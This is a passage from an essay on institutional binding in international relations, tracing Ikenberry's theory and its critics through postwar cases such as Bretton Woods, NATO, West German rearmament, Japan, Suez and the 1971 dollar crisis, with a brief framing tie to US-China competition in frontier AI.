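# Binding Allies and Binding Rivals: Postwar Order-Building and Frontier AI

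## What institutional binding is and when it is expected to work

Institutional binding is a strategy in which states, including the strongest, tie themselves together through institutions that are hard to leave and that limit how each member uses its power. The best-known example followed the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led other countries in founding the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), and it signed a security treaty with Japan. West Germany, Italy and Japan, all recent enemies, joined this system within about a decade. Its members gained some say in how the United States used its power.

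The Soviet Union took a seat in the United Nations but stayed out of the economic and military bodies. The United States pursued a policy of containment toward it, using counter-pressure to stop Soviet expansion without going to war or bringing the Soviet Union into a common order. The main competitors in frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, are the United States and China, so it has become a practical question whether a leading state could bind a rival the way the United States bound its friends. The answer depends on what binding requires, and G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton University, has developed the fullest theory of that.

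### The bargain after a great war

Ikenberry (2001), in *After Victory*, compared the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945, and studied the last three closely. A war on that scale destroys the old rules and leaves a winner with a sudden surplus of power, which Ikenberry likened to a windfall. The winner has three broad choices. It can dominate, using its strength to prevail in each dispute as it arises. It can withdraw and go home. Or it can try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting international order of rules, institutions and expectations that other states accept.

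Weaker and defeated states cannot tell in advance which course the winner will take. They fear both domination and abandonment, since the state that could crush them may be the only one able to protect them or lend them money. A winner that wants a lasting order has to calm both fears at once. Assurances are not enough, because a government can drop them when they become inconvenient. The winner needs to make a credible commitment, a promise others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would do the winner more harm than good.

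Ikenberry describes institutional binding as an exchange. The leading state practices strategic restraint by accepting institutions that limit arbitrary uses of its power. The other states accept lock-in by agreeing to rules that favor the leader, which they expect to outlast its period of greatest strength.

It is not obvious that either side should want this. In the preface to the 2019 edition, translated in *Po zwycięstwie*, Ikenberry took up two objections on the leader's side: institutions that cannot restrain a powerful state are a waste of effort to create, and a powerful state should keep well away from any that can. He replied that institutions make other states more willing to cooperate, so the leader needs fewer resources to enforce its wishes, and that they continue to produce benefits after its power has declined. His example is the IMF, which strengthens and prolongs American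 economic influence.

Weaker states that expect the leader to decline might do better to wait and bargain later from a stronger position. Ikenberry's explanation for why they agree early is that they have to rebuild after the war and want their gains soon, while the leader has more power than it can use at once and can invest some of it. In return for accepting terms that favor the leader, the weaker states get a more predictable partner and "voice opportunities", regular channels through which they can press their case. They may also be able to renegotiate once they recover.

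Institutional binding is supposed to strengthen over time. As trade, military planning and law grow up around the institutions, states have more to lose by leaving. Companies, officials and voters who benefit from the institutions form coalitions that make it difficult for a leader to withdraw. The theory relies heavily on this gradual process because no court or police force above states can hold them to a bargain.

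### Limiting the returns to power

In an unrestrained contest between states, the winner uses what it gains to win the next round more easily. Binding institutions, in Ikenberry's phrase, "limit the returns to power". He took the idea from constitutional government, where a party that wins an election gets to govern but cannot abolish the next election, so the losers can accept defeat without risking everything. An international order has "constitutional" features to the extent that a state that pulls ahead cannot make its lead permanent. An order that rests only on a balance of power, or on one state's coercion, has no such features.

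European voting rules give a concrete case. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Daniel Verdier, whose subject in *European Integration as a Solution to War* (2005) was how France and its neighbors dealt with the prospect of a stronger Germany, pointed out that the first European Community gave France, Germany and Italy equal votes in 1952. The largest members stayed equal for decades while Germany outgrew the others. When they wrote, Germany had 22% of the European Union's population and 11% of the votes when its Council of Ministers decided by majority. Economic growth made Germans richer without giving their government more votes. (The Lisbon Treaty later brought population into the count, so limits of this kind can loosen.)

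### The two conditions

According to Ikenberry, how far a leading state can take institutional binding depends on the size of the power gap after the war and whether the states that make the settlement are democracies.

A large gap in power helps because it gives each side something to trade. The leader can give up short-term gains it hardly needs in return for agreements that benefit it later. The weaker states have more reason to seek protection by rules because the leader could do them more harm. In the preface, Ikenberry went further, writing that inequality is itself a motive for the bargain. Allison Turney (2017), in a doctoral dissertation on alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003, similarly argued that a major power extends the reach of its foreign policy while the minor one gains a security guarantee, so alliances between unequal states should have deeper institutions, and have them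 more often, than alliances between equals.

But the stronger the leader, the less any institution can constrain it, so a power gap that makes the bargain attractive also makes the leader's commitment harder to believe.

Ikenberry sees democracy as the remedy for that. Foreign governments can follow a democracy's debates in its legislature and press and lobby its decision-makers, so they get warning of a change of course and a chance to influence it. He also argues that institutions are "stickier" between democracies because they connect with parties, courts and businesses that are partly independent of the government of the day. His contrasting case is the Vienna settlement of 1815, which bound the great powers together loosely. A proposed general guarantee of security failed, chiefly because the states involved could not make binding commitments. The personal and erratic foreign policy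 of Tsar Alexander of Russia was the clearest sign of this.

The conditions make a settlement possible but do not guarantee one. In 1919 most of the Western victors were democracies and the Europeans wanted an American security commitment, so Ikenberry judged that a bargain was within reach. He blamed its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubborn ideas about law and institutions and on the poor use of American power. He may be right, but this reading makes the theory hard to test, since any failure under favorable conditions can be blamed on bad statesmanship. There are also only three cases, and both conditions were most favorable in 1945, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

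The Cold War complicates the evidence further, because a common enemy would have held the Western states together anyway. Ikenberry acknowledged this and treated the 1990s as the better test. Many realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected NATO to weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed. NATO survived, and in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), Ikenberry argued that the realists had neglected how institutions bind states and how the United States restrained itself. He returned to the argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. He has since described his early claims about the order's continuity as too strong. Critics doubt that the institutions ever restrained the United States much.

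### A peer rival

A peer rival is a competing state strong enough to resist or harm the leading state. The Soviet Union was a non-democratic peer rival, and China is one today.

Without a power gap, the leader has no surplus power to give up at little risk, because any freedom of action it concedes might decide the contest. The rival can defend itself, so it has less to fear from domination and little to lose if the leader abandons it. It therefore has little reason to accept the leader's rules in exchange for reassurance. If the rival is also growing faster, it can sensibly wait for better terms, which the ruined countries of 1945 could not.

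A rival's lack of democracy makes binding even harder. Outsiders cannot easily see how its government reaches decisions or find people inside it to lobby. A ruler who wants to drop a commitment also faces fewer domestic groups with both an interest in keeping it and the power to object. On a plain reading of Ikenberry, such a rival therefore fails both tests.

The same chapter of *After Victory* also supports the opposite view. Ikenberry wrote that the strategy of the peacemakers of 1815, 1919 and 1945 was to tie "potentially rival and mutually threatening states together". He quoted the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that statesmen at Vienna concluded that "menacing states could best be contained by keeping close ties on them". If the purpose of binding is to contain threatening states, rivals are the states most worth binding.

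Ikenberry has applied the argument to China. In *The Rise of China and the Future of the West* (2008), he argued that the American-led order could remain dominant while taking in a more powerful China, provided that Washington strengthened the order first. Part of his reasoning was that China might overtake the United States but would find it much harder to overtake the Western countries combined. Counting the whole coalition restores the power gap but does not help meet the other condition, and joining an order that others have built differs from two equals binding each other.

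He also thought that binding among allies could reassure a rival that remained outside. On his account, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany within NATO in 1990 partly because Western institutions made it less likely that Western states would exploit Soviet weakness. If so, the Soviet Union benefited from binding even though it was not itself bound.

The two strands of the theory are compatible if one separates the wish to bind from the ability to do it. States have most reason to want a binding arrangement with a country they fear. They are best able to make one when that country is temporarily much weaker and its politics are open. West Germany in 1950 met all these conditions. Its neighbors feared its future strength, it was under occupation, and it was a democracy. States have the same reason to bind a rival already at full strength, but they lack the opportunity.

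### Older versions of the idea

Before Ikenberry, the historian Paul Schroeder also saw alliances as a means of control. In a 1976 essay on the alliances of 1815 to 1939, he argued that they were "tools of management" as well as "weapons of power". Governments often entered an alliance to restrain the ally, and sometimes allied with a state that threatened them, because a treaty gave them a claim to be consulted and a means of holding the other state back. Schroeder's great powers were mostly monarchies and empires, and some were near equals, so his examples lack both of Ikenberry's conditions, but their ties were also much looser than NATO's. Jeremy Pressman has since applied the idea to the twentieth century. According to a review by Ikenberry, Pressman's *Warring Friends* found restraining partners to be as important a motive for alliances as mutual protection.

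Joseph Grieco, a realist political scientist, looked at binding from the weaker partner's side. Realists had trouble explaining why France and Italy agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to share a currency with a stronger Germany. Grieco (1996), in *State interests and institutional rule trajectories*, proposed that weaker but still influential partners seek rules that give them an effective voice, so that the stronger partner cannot simply dominate them. Much of Western Europe was already following the German central bank's lead on interest rates, and a common central bank would give France and Italy a say in those decisions.

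Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier dealt with the case closest to a rivalry, in which a group of states fears a country that is weak now and will be strong later. The group could start a preventive war to stop that country from gaining a dangerous advantage. Binding is the alternative, if the rising state can make its own future defection damaging enough to itself that the others believe its promise. They expected binding to be less likely when the coming shift in power is large, when war seems likely to bring few losses, when governments value their sovereignty highly, and when membership brings few gains and leaving carries little penalty. They did not include democracy among these conditions, and noted that Germany's turn to democracy in 1918 had not prevented the next war. On their view, binding a non-democratic rival is possible in principle, but the difficulty is finding a penalty for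 exit that a strong state would feel.

### Binding and balancing

A government that binds a threatening state brings it into a shared institution and accepts limits on its own freedom in order to limit the other's. Balancing is the more familiar response. A government that balances builds up its own forces or joins an alliance against the threat, and remains free to change partners. Containment was a long-running example of balancing.

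Balancing can feed an arms race and leaves each side unsure of the other's plans, while binding exposes members to one another. A state that joins in bad faith learns what its partners are doing, may block their decisions, and can leave when it has what it wants. Members can tolerate this risk from a weak partner, but it is serious when the partner is an equal.

A single institution can both balance against a rival and bind an ally. NATO balanced against the Soviet Union and placed West Germany's new army under allied supervision. In the early 1950s these aims conflicted for France, because the quickest way to add German divisions against the Soviet Union also gave France the least control over them.

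### Four depths of tie

"Binding" covers arrangements of four depths, which differ greatly in what they require of a state. A rival that would refuse one might accept another.

| Depth of tie | What the states do | What leaving costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and alert channels | Exchange information and warnings | Very little | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Verified limits | Keep to a cap or ban and check one another | The return of the other side's weapons or activity | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
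| Joint institutions | Decide together, through a body with its own rules and staff | A lost voice, and lost benefits of membership | NATO |
| Pooled assets | Put the means of power under common control | The assets themselves, or the price of replacing them | The European Coal and Steel Community |

Talks and alert channels reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but they alone do not bind, because each government can still do everything it could do before. A verified limit does restrain power. It needs no joint decisions, only a way for each side to check the other, and it usually comes with a right to withdraw. The United States used that right in 2019, when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after six months' notice, having accused Russia of breaking it.

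Joint institutions go further because members must accept decisions they did not make alone. Much depends on the voting rules. A veto protects every member from being overruled, and Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that such rules can keep cooperation stable while power shifts between members. NATO's members decide by consensus, but they kept their national armies, so French leaders thought the alliance an inadequate guarantee against Germany.

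The deepest joint institutions pool their members' assets. The Coal and Steel Community put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority when officials believed that no country could wage war without these materials. The European Defence Community, which the French parliament rejected in 1954, would have mixed national contingents in one army with a common budget and procurement. A government that left would have had to rebuild its own force before it could act alone.

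Ikenberry's two conditions apply mainly to joint institutions and pooled assets, where a state must trust how others will decide years from now. A verified limit requires less trust, provided that inspectors or satellites can observe what is being limited, and two hostile governments of equal strength can want one. Joint institutions and pooled assets also involve sacrifices that even the states proposing them have tried to avoid. France proposed Euratom, a European agency with a monopoly on buying and owning fissile material, partly to keep Germany from building a bomb, while continuing its own nuclear weapons programme under national control.

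## Western Europe and Japan after 1945

The American settlement with Western Europe and Japan is the main evidence that institutional binding can work. Washington offered a bargain to Britain, France and their smaller neighbors, friendly states that the war had left poor and short of dollars. It set conditions for restoring independence to West Germany and Japan, which were defeated enemies under military occupation.

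### Bretton Woods

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to agree on postwar rules for money and lending. They founded the IMF to lend to governments that ran short of foreign currency, and the World Bank to finance reconstruction. Each member would hold its currency at a fixed value and change that value only to correct a lasting imbalance. The United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce.

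The main American concession was the promise to exchange other governments' dollars for gold, which let those governments drain American gold reserves if the United States overspent. American negotiators also accepted a "scarce currency" clause, which let members restrict their purchases from a country if the IMF ran short of its currency. The dollar was the most likely to run short, but the IMF never used the clause.

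The United States kept control of the institutions. Votes depended mainly on how much money each member paid in, and the United States held about a third of them, enough to veto any amendment to the IMF's charter, which needed four-fifths. It also limited how generous the system would be, refusing the very large overdrafts that John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led the British delegation, had wanted for members. Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, recounts that Keynes became so bitter that in March 1946 he drafted an article urging Britain not to join. He was persuaded to drop it because Britain needed an American loan and could not get one without joining.

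The other members gained a source of emergency credit, a vote and the right to exchange dollars for American gold. These were of little use for more than a decade. The main European countries did not make their currencies convertible at fixed rates until December 1958, and Trachtenberg attributes that step to the dollars the United States spent abroad for Cold War purposes and says the IMF helped little. Harry Dexter White, the American co-designer of the system, admitted in 1948 that the IMF and the World Bank had achieved much less than he had expected. The World Bank lent Western Europe about $500 million for reconstruction, compared with about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan.

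### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall offered Europe American aid on the unusual condition that the Europeans draw up the program themselves, and do so jointly. The Soviet Union walked out of the early talks and made its satellites stay away, so sixteen countries met in Paris that summer without them. Their first request came to about $29 billion. American officials objected that the governments had merely added up their national requests, and sent them back to plan together. The final request was about $22 billion, of which Congress eventually provided a little over half.

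The recipients of Marshall Plan aid set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, and in 1948 the Americans insisted that its members divide the aid among themselves. Each government therefore had to show the others its budget and import plans and defend its share. The arguments were so painful that by 1949 the members had fallen back on fixed proportions.

Besides giving aid, the United States gave up some of its own trading interests. During the war it had demanded an end to trade discrimination, yet it put $350 million into the European Payments Union of 1950, which helped Western Europeans trade with one another while they continued to restrict American goods. The United States could still stop the aid, because Congress approved it one year at a time. An American agency also had a mission in each capital, and governments that sold donated goods to their own citizens needed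 the agency's agreement to spend most of the proceeds.

The recipients gained more than dollars. Because the program included the western zones of Germany, France could hope for German coal and some say in how German industry recovered. The joint planning still fell short of American hopes. Although the United States was paying for its partners' recovery, it could not make them merge their economies. It wanted a customs union and an organization with real authority over its members, but the British government refused both, and decisions continued to require unanimity.

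### The North Atlantic Treaty

Even with economic aid, Western Europeans feared Soviet power and worried that the Americans would go home as they had after 1919. Britain, France and the Low Countries signed a defense pact in Brussels in March 1948, partly to show Washington that they were willing to contribute to their own defense. In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European states signed the North Atlantic Treaty.

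That signature ended the United States' long-standing refusal to join peacetime alliances outside the Americas. Under Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member must take only "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The Europeans had wanted something closer to the Brussels pact, whose members owed one another all the military help in their power, but American senators would not accept a treaty that could take the country to war without a vote in Congress. During the hearings, Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured them that the treaty did not mean stationing large numbers of troops in Europe permanently.

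The Korean War overturned that assurance. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, European governments feared that Germany would be next, and the allies built an integrated command, a single headquarters to direct national forces in wartime. General Dwight Eisenhower became its first commander in December 1950, and four more American divisions followed in 1951. Those troops did more than Article 5 to make the American promise credible, because a Soviet attack would have killed Americans from the first day.

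The command also preserved American control. Its head has always been an American officer who also leads a separate command of American forces in Europe. According to Trachtenberg, the United States set up that separate command early on so that it could fight without waiting for NATO. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, the United States made plans with Britain and France in case the Soviets cut off the city, but it was ready to act alone if its allies held back.

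The Europeans gained American protection that would be awkward to withdraw. Trachtenberg is skeptical of much of Ikenberry's account but accepts this part. He argues that an American promise to West Germany alone would have carried less weight, even with American soldiers stationed there. Including members as small as Luxembourg and Iceland made the alliance look like a defense of Western civilization and made it harder to treat as a temporary convenience.

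### West Germany

In 1945 the victors took over the government of Germany entirely. When the western zones became the Federal Republic in 1949, Britain, France and the United States kept control of its foreign policy and disarmament. A separate international authority decided how much of the Ruhr's coal and steel the Germans had to export.

The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed what became the Coal and Steel Community in May 1950. Controls imposed on Germany alone would cause resentment and probably not last, so Schuman offered controls that applied to France as well. The terms appealed to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, because his country did not yet have the control over coal and steel that it was being asked to pool. A common body on which Germans sat as equals would replace an authority that gave them orders. The treaty was to last fifty years and had no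 exit clause. The United States stayed outside the Community but helped to bring it about. John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, pressed Ruhr industrialists who did not want their combines broken up.

German rearmament was a harder problem. In September 1950 the United States told its allies that it would send more troops and an American commander if they accepted German divisions. France refused and proposed the European Defence Community, a mixed army that would have included German soldiers without giving Germany an army of its own. American officials disliked the idea at first but later backed it enthusiastically. Six countries signed the treaty in May 1952. France then delayed for two years, during which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy toward Europe. In August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the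 treaty by 319 votes to 264. Many deputies were unwilling to dissolve most of the French army to control the German one, especially while Britain kept its forces separate.

Within two months the allies had a replacement. Under the Paris Agreements of October 1954, West Germany regained most of its sovereignty and entered NATO with a national army. In return it accepted limits that no other member had:

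- It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.
- It could build long-range missiles, strategic bombers and larger warships only if NATO's commander asked for them and two-thirds of a new body, the Western European Union, agreed.
- It capped its army at the size planned under the failed treaty, about twelve divisions, and put its combat forces under NATO's command.
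- It promised never to use force to reunify the country or change its borders.
- Britain, France and the United States kept their rights over Berlin and over any future reunification.

An agency of the Western European Union checked arms levels, and Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the Continent.

France rejected the European Defence Community but accepted the looser Western European Union because the latter came with British and American troops. Weapons limits, inspections and foreign garrisons restrained West Germany in place of a shared army. West Germany's promise not to make nuclear weapons was narrower than it looked, since it did not cover weapons acquired from abroad. The United States had to apply further pressure in 1963 to settle the country's non-nuclear status.

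### Japan

The occupation of Japan was almost entirely American. General Douglas MacArthur's staff broke up Japan's armed forces and drafted the 1947 constitution, in which the country renounced war. On September 8, 1951, Japan signed a peace treaty with 48 countries in San Francisco and, a few hours later, a security treaty with the United States alone.

The security treaty was much less generous than NATO's. It allowed the United States to keep forces in and around Japan but did not oblige it to defend the country. Those forces could put down riots if the Japanese government asked, and Japan could not offer bases to any other country without American consent. The treaty had no expiry date. The United States also kept governing Okinawa, where it had its largest bases, until 1972. Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, had little choice, since the occupation would not end without an arrangement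 for American troops. He also had to promise Dulles that Japan would make peace with the Chinese government on Taiwan and would not deal with the government in Beijing.

Yet Japan gained a good deal. It could spend little on its army and concentrate on growth, and the United States opened its market to Japanese goods and sponsored Japan's entry into the world trade system in 1955, over the reluctance of Britain and others. Japan later obtained better terms in the revised treaty of 1960, which committed the United States to defend Japan, removed the clause on riots and required consultation before major changes in how American forces used their bases. The revision set off enormous protests, mainly by people who wanted no military alliance at all.

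Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, describes the whole system as two bargains. In one, the United States supplied protection and access to its markets and technology, and its partners gave it diplomatic and logistical support. In the other, set out earlier in *After Victory*, the United States exercised restraint and its partners accepted its leadership. Japan clearly got the first bargain, but it is difficult to find much of the second in the early years.

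### Separate treaties in Asia

The United States signed security treaties with the Philippines in August 1951, with Australia and New Zealand and separately with Japan that September, with South Korea in 1953, and with Taiwan in 1954. All except the three-way pact with Australia and New Zealand were "hub and spoke" ties, in which each partner had a promise from Washington but none from the other partners.

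Dulles floated a Pacific pact at the beginning of 1951. It failed largely because its intended members feared Japan more than communism. Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines would accept a soft peace with Japan only if they got an American guarantee against a Japanese revival. Britain objected to being left out. Japan's new constitution made it doubtful that the country could promise to defend anyone else. Asia also had no two neighbors ready to tie themselves to each other, as the French and German governments were in 1950.

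American preferences also mattered. The political scientist Victor Cha argues that Washington chose bilateral treaties because they gave it more control over partners who might start a war. Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, opposed the armistice in Korea and released some 25,000 prisoners in June 1953 to wreck it. When he got a treaty, South Korean forces stayed under an American-led command. Chiang Kai-shek, who hoped to reconquer the Chinese mainland from Taiwan, had to agree not to use force without American consent. A larger alliance would have given both men an audience and possibly some votes. Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein put more weight on attitudes, arguing that American officials saw Western Europeans as members of their own community and Asians as foreign and inferior.

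Asia fits poorly with the theory that a wide gap in power encourages deep institutions. The gap between the United States and its partners was wider there than in Europe, but the institutions were shallower. Ikenberry's second condition, democracy, explains part of this, because South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships, but Japan was a democracy by 1951. A state strong enough to deal with each partner separately has less reason to give them a common forum. Ikenberry has acknowledged that the Asian system partly resembles a "neo-imperial" way of organizing allies, through client states and special relationships. He thinks this approach is too costly to last, though the Asian system has lasted more than seventy years.

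### What defeat contributed

West Germany and Japan make binding look powerful. *Liberal Leviathan* (Ikenberry, 2011) counts their change from enemies into partners among the postwar order's great achievements, along with the pacts of mutual restraint that let France and Germany live in peace.

But Germany and Japan had both surrendered. Foreign armies occupied them, and the governments that had made war were gone, their leaders dead, on trial or barred from office. The occupiers had disarmed both countries before anyone asked them to promise restraint, so the terms the victors offered in 1951 and 1954 relaxed existing restrictions. Adenauer gained an army by agreeing to limits on it, and Yoshida regained sovereignty by agreeing to foreign bases. A government that already has an army, a nuclear arsenal and full sovereignty would have to give something up to accept the same terms.

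The new leaders also wanted the tie for reasons of their own. Adenauer distrusted German nationalism and wanted to anchor the country in the West before a successor could bargain with Moscow. Yoshida wanted to leave defense to the Americans. Both faced strong opponents at home, and in West Germany the Social Democrats fought rearmament for years because they thought it would make the country's division permanent. The occupation had removed the people who would have stopped the two leaders from acting on their views, but it did not force them to hold those views.

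### Did the institutions restrain the United States?

Ikenberry's theory also requires the institutions to have limited the United States. Randall Schweller, a realist at Ohio State University, thought they could not. *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (Schweller, 2001), a review of *After Victory*, praised the account of how victors practice restraint but doubted that binding institutions restrained them. Schweller argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". Institutions that can bind weaker members have a strong state behind them, which can ignore them, while institutions independent of the strong state have no means of making it obey.

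John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, doubted Ikenberry's account of the postwar order. *Bound to Fail* (2019) argues that the West's Cold War system was a "bounded order", and neither liberal nor international. A great power builds a bounded order to organize its own side for competition with a rival, and the Soviet Union had one too. On this view, NATO and the economic bodies served to mobilize the West against Moscow, and the United States restrained itself, so far as it did, because it needed strong and willing allies.

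The dates support Mearsheimer on several points. Marshall aid, the North Atlantic Treaty and German rearmament all followed alarms about Soviet or communist expansion. The Cold War cannot explain the design of Bretton Woods, which was agreed when American officials still expected the Soviet Union to join. But the money that made the system work came later, for Cold War reasons. Ikenberry accepts that a common enemy helped hold the West together. He conceded in 2005 that a formal alliance might not have emerged as it did without the Cold War, though he thinks the Western states would have needed some security tie anyway.

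### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel on a plan to take it back, and at the end of October all three attacked without telling the United States. President Eisenhower was furious. After Britain and France vetoed action in the UN Security Council, the United States led the call for a ceasefire in the General Assembly. Investors began selling sterling, and Britain needed dollars to defend its currency. The United States refused to help, and blocked Britain's access to the IMF, until Britain agreed to stop fighting and withdraw. Britain halted on November 6 and received the IMF loan in December, after announcing its withdrawal.

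This is close to what Schweller would predict. The strongest member used an institution to discipline a weaker member, and Britain received the money it had hoped for in 1944, but on American conditions. Consultation within NATO failed on both sides, as the allies hid their plans from the leader and the leader forced them to retreat without first working out a common position.

Eisenhower did have a principle at stake, and told Americans that there could not be one law for opponents and another for friends. His stance can be read as restraint, since supporting two allies against Egypt would have been easier. But the United States also had strong interests in opposing them, above all its fear of driving Arab governments toward Moscow. Nor did it hold to the principle for long. In 1961 it backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs. A Cato Institute critique of the postwar order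 cites that episode among many others, and argues that the United States did not bind itself by the rules of the order it was building and often stretched or broke them.

The Suez crisis led to more consultation. In December 1956 NATO's members adopted a report by three foreign ministers that urged governments to discuss major decisions with their allies before making them. The British concluded that they should never again be so at odds with Washington. The French sped up work on their own nuclear bomb because they no longer thought they could rely on the United States.

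### The dollar, 1971

The gold promise of 1944 is a better test because it limited the United States. After 1958, the United States spent more dollars abroad than foreigners spent on American goods and assets. Other governments accumulated the surplus dollars, which they had a legal right to exchange for gold. If they had all done so, the United States would have run out of gold.

On one reading of the years that followed, the rule was a sham. French officials under President Charles de Gaulle called the dollar's position an "exorbitant privilege" because foreigners were in effect lending the United States the money for its investments and wars. American officials also pressed governments that depended on American troops, above all West Germany's, to hold on to their dollars. Trachtenberg disagrees, pointing out that American officials hated this supposed privilege. France might really cash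 in its dollars, so to protect the gold, American governments restricted investment abroad, borrowed from foreign central banks and asked Japan and Hong Kong to hold back their exports. They also counted the foreign-exchange cost of keeping soldiers overseas. The economist Milton Friedman told Congress in 1963 that officials were going "hat in hand" to foreign central banks.

For about thirteen years, the institution imposed costs on its most powerful member. On August 15, 1971, President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports. Nixon had not consulted the allies, and the head of the IMF learned of the decision that evening. The surcharge stayed until December, when West Germany, Japan and others agreed to raise the value of their currencies. By 1973 the fixed rates had collapsed. Treasury Secretary George Shultz wanted the United States to have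 the freedom over its exchange rate that other countries already had.

Schweller was right about the moment of decision, when the rule did not hold, but less right about the years before it. American officials would not have had to beg if the system had been a mere instrument of American power. The episode counts most against the idea that binding works by making exit harmful, because the United States left and suffered no obvious harm. World trade rose only from about 22% to 24% of world GDP during the 1960s, then climbed steeply after the system broke down and reached 61% in 2008. Trachtenberg concludes that institutions can cause disorder and that ending them can bring more order. That goes rather far, since trade agreements, container shipping and the growth of Asia also contributed to the rise in trade. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that fixed exchange rates held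 the Western economies together.

Defenders of the theory can point out that the rest of the system survived. No ally left NATO over the dollar, and the IMF took on new work. Members could renegotiate one part of the system because the other parts, especially the American troops, stayed in place.

### Survival after the Soviet Union

Ikenberry's main reply to the realists is that the order outlived the Soviet threat. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) noted that ten years after the Cold War neither Germany nor Japan had moved away from the United States, and that both alliances had recently grown closer. Ikenberry quotes the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who found that governments in Europe and Asia worried less that the United States would be overbearing than that it would drift away. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power,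 had expected weaker states to band together against a single superpower. He answered that this would happen but that theory could not predict when, which makes his claim hard to disprove.

The Western bloc's survival counts against the simplest version of Mearsheimer's view. If the bloc had existed only to fight the Soviet Union, it should have dissolved or at least shrunk after the Soviet collapse, but NATO expanded. The bloc's survival does not show that institutions were the cause, however. Schweller argued that the industrial democracies shared goals and values and had no reason to fear American intentions, so their lasting institutions were a consequence of their peace with one another. He also denied that the United States had behaved like a bound power after 1991, citing its interventions in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans.

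In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), Robert Jervis agreed with Schweller that institutions cannot stop a major power at the point of decision, and found him more convincing than Ikenberry on the United States. But he argued that Schweller was looking too late, because institutions work earlier, by building habits and constituencies and by determining which tools a government will have when a crisis comes. Jervis suggested that Germany has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO had met its needs for security and status years before. Schweller replied that such a claim is very hard to disprove, and proposed a test. States should depart from institutional rules less often over time if Jervis is right, even when the leading state is losing relative power, and more often if the realists are right.

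In 1971, just as Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States, it broke the gold rule, which fits the realist side of that test. The record of the alliances through the 1990s fits Jervis better, but the United States was gaining relative power then, so this is not the hard case Schweller asked for. Evidence from more recent years is less favorable to the institutions. After Vice President J. D. Vance attacked European governments at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States.

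Trachtenberg offers the most useful explanation of when the allies did restrain Washington. They got their way on German rearmament in late 1950 and again in 1954, against heavy American pressure, and in the early 1960s they let an American plan for a shared nuclear fleet die. In his account, they succeeded because the United States needed willing partners to balance Soviet power and could not build a coalition out of governments that refused to cooperate, even weak ones such as West Germany's before it was sovereign. NATO's rules had little to do with it. De Gaulle took this reasoning furthest, arguing that the Americans were in Europe for their own interests and that Europeans therefore owed them no obedience. If this is right, the allies' influence came largely from having a shared enemy, and the institutions gave them a place to use it.

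Fear of the Soviet Union explains why France wanted American troops, but not why it came to accept German ones. To accept them, France needed the weapons limits, the inspectors and the common command, which continued to apply whether or not relations with Moscow were tense. The evidence that the institutions bound their members is strongest for former enemies and weakest for the United States.

Glaser (2019) mainly criticizes the idea of a liberal international order for being inward looking, because it concerns how members treat one another and hardly at all how they deal with states outside the order. In the 1940s the most important outside state was the Soviet Union, to which the United States had also offered a place.

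## The Soviet Union from 1944 to 1949

Between 1944 and 1947 the United States and its partners offered the Soviet Union a place in four postwar arrangements. Moscow helped to write the Bretton Woods agreements but did not ratify them. It joined the United Nations once it was sure of a veto. It rejected the American plan for atomic energy and walked out of the Marshall Plan talks. Historians still argue over whether the West excluded the Soviet Union or Moscow chose to stay out, and the answer differs from one offer to the next.

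### Bretton Woods

Harry Dexter White wanted the Soviet Union in the IMF, and the Soviet delegation to the 1944 conference bargained as if it expected to join. It won a quota of $1.2 billion, just behind Britain's $1.3 billion. Quotas determined each member's payments and votes, so the Soviet Union would have had the third-largest vote. The other delegations also accepted a clause that let a government change its currency's value without the IMF's consent if the change did not affect other members' transactions. The clause suited the Soviet Union, where the state ran all foreign trade. In return, the Soviet Union would have had to pay part of its quota in gold and report its gold stocks and trade figures to the IMF.

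Soviet specialists in finance and trade advised the government to join the International Monetary Fund. Minkova, in *The Soviet delegation considers USSR joining the International Monetary Fund advisable*, concluded from Soviet records that the government was ready to make large concessions for a part in shaping the postwar economy. She dates its change of mind to the autumn of 1945 and attributes the change entirely to politics, including a misreading of the economic bargaining between Washington and London. Moscow had asked the United States for a $6 billion loan in January 1945 and had not received one, while Britain got $3.75 billion that December. Soviet Foreign Ministry officials argued that joining without a loan would look like weakness. The Soviet Union did not sign by the deadline of December 31, 1945. According to Klyausova (2016), most accounts hold that Moscow never officially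 explained its decision.

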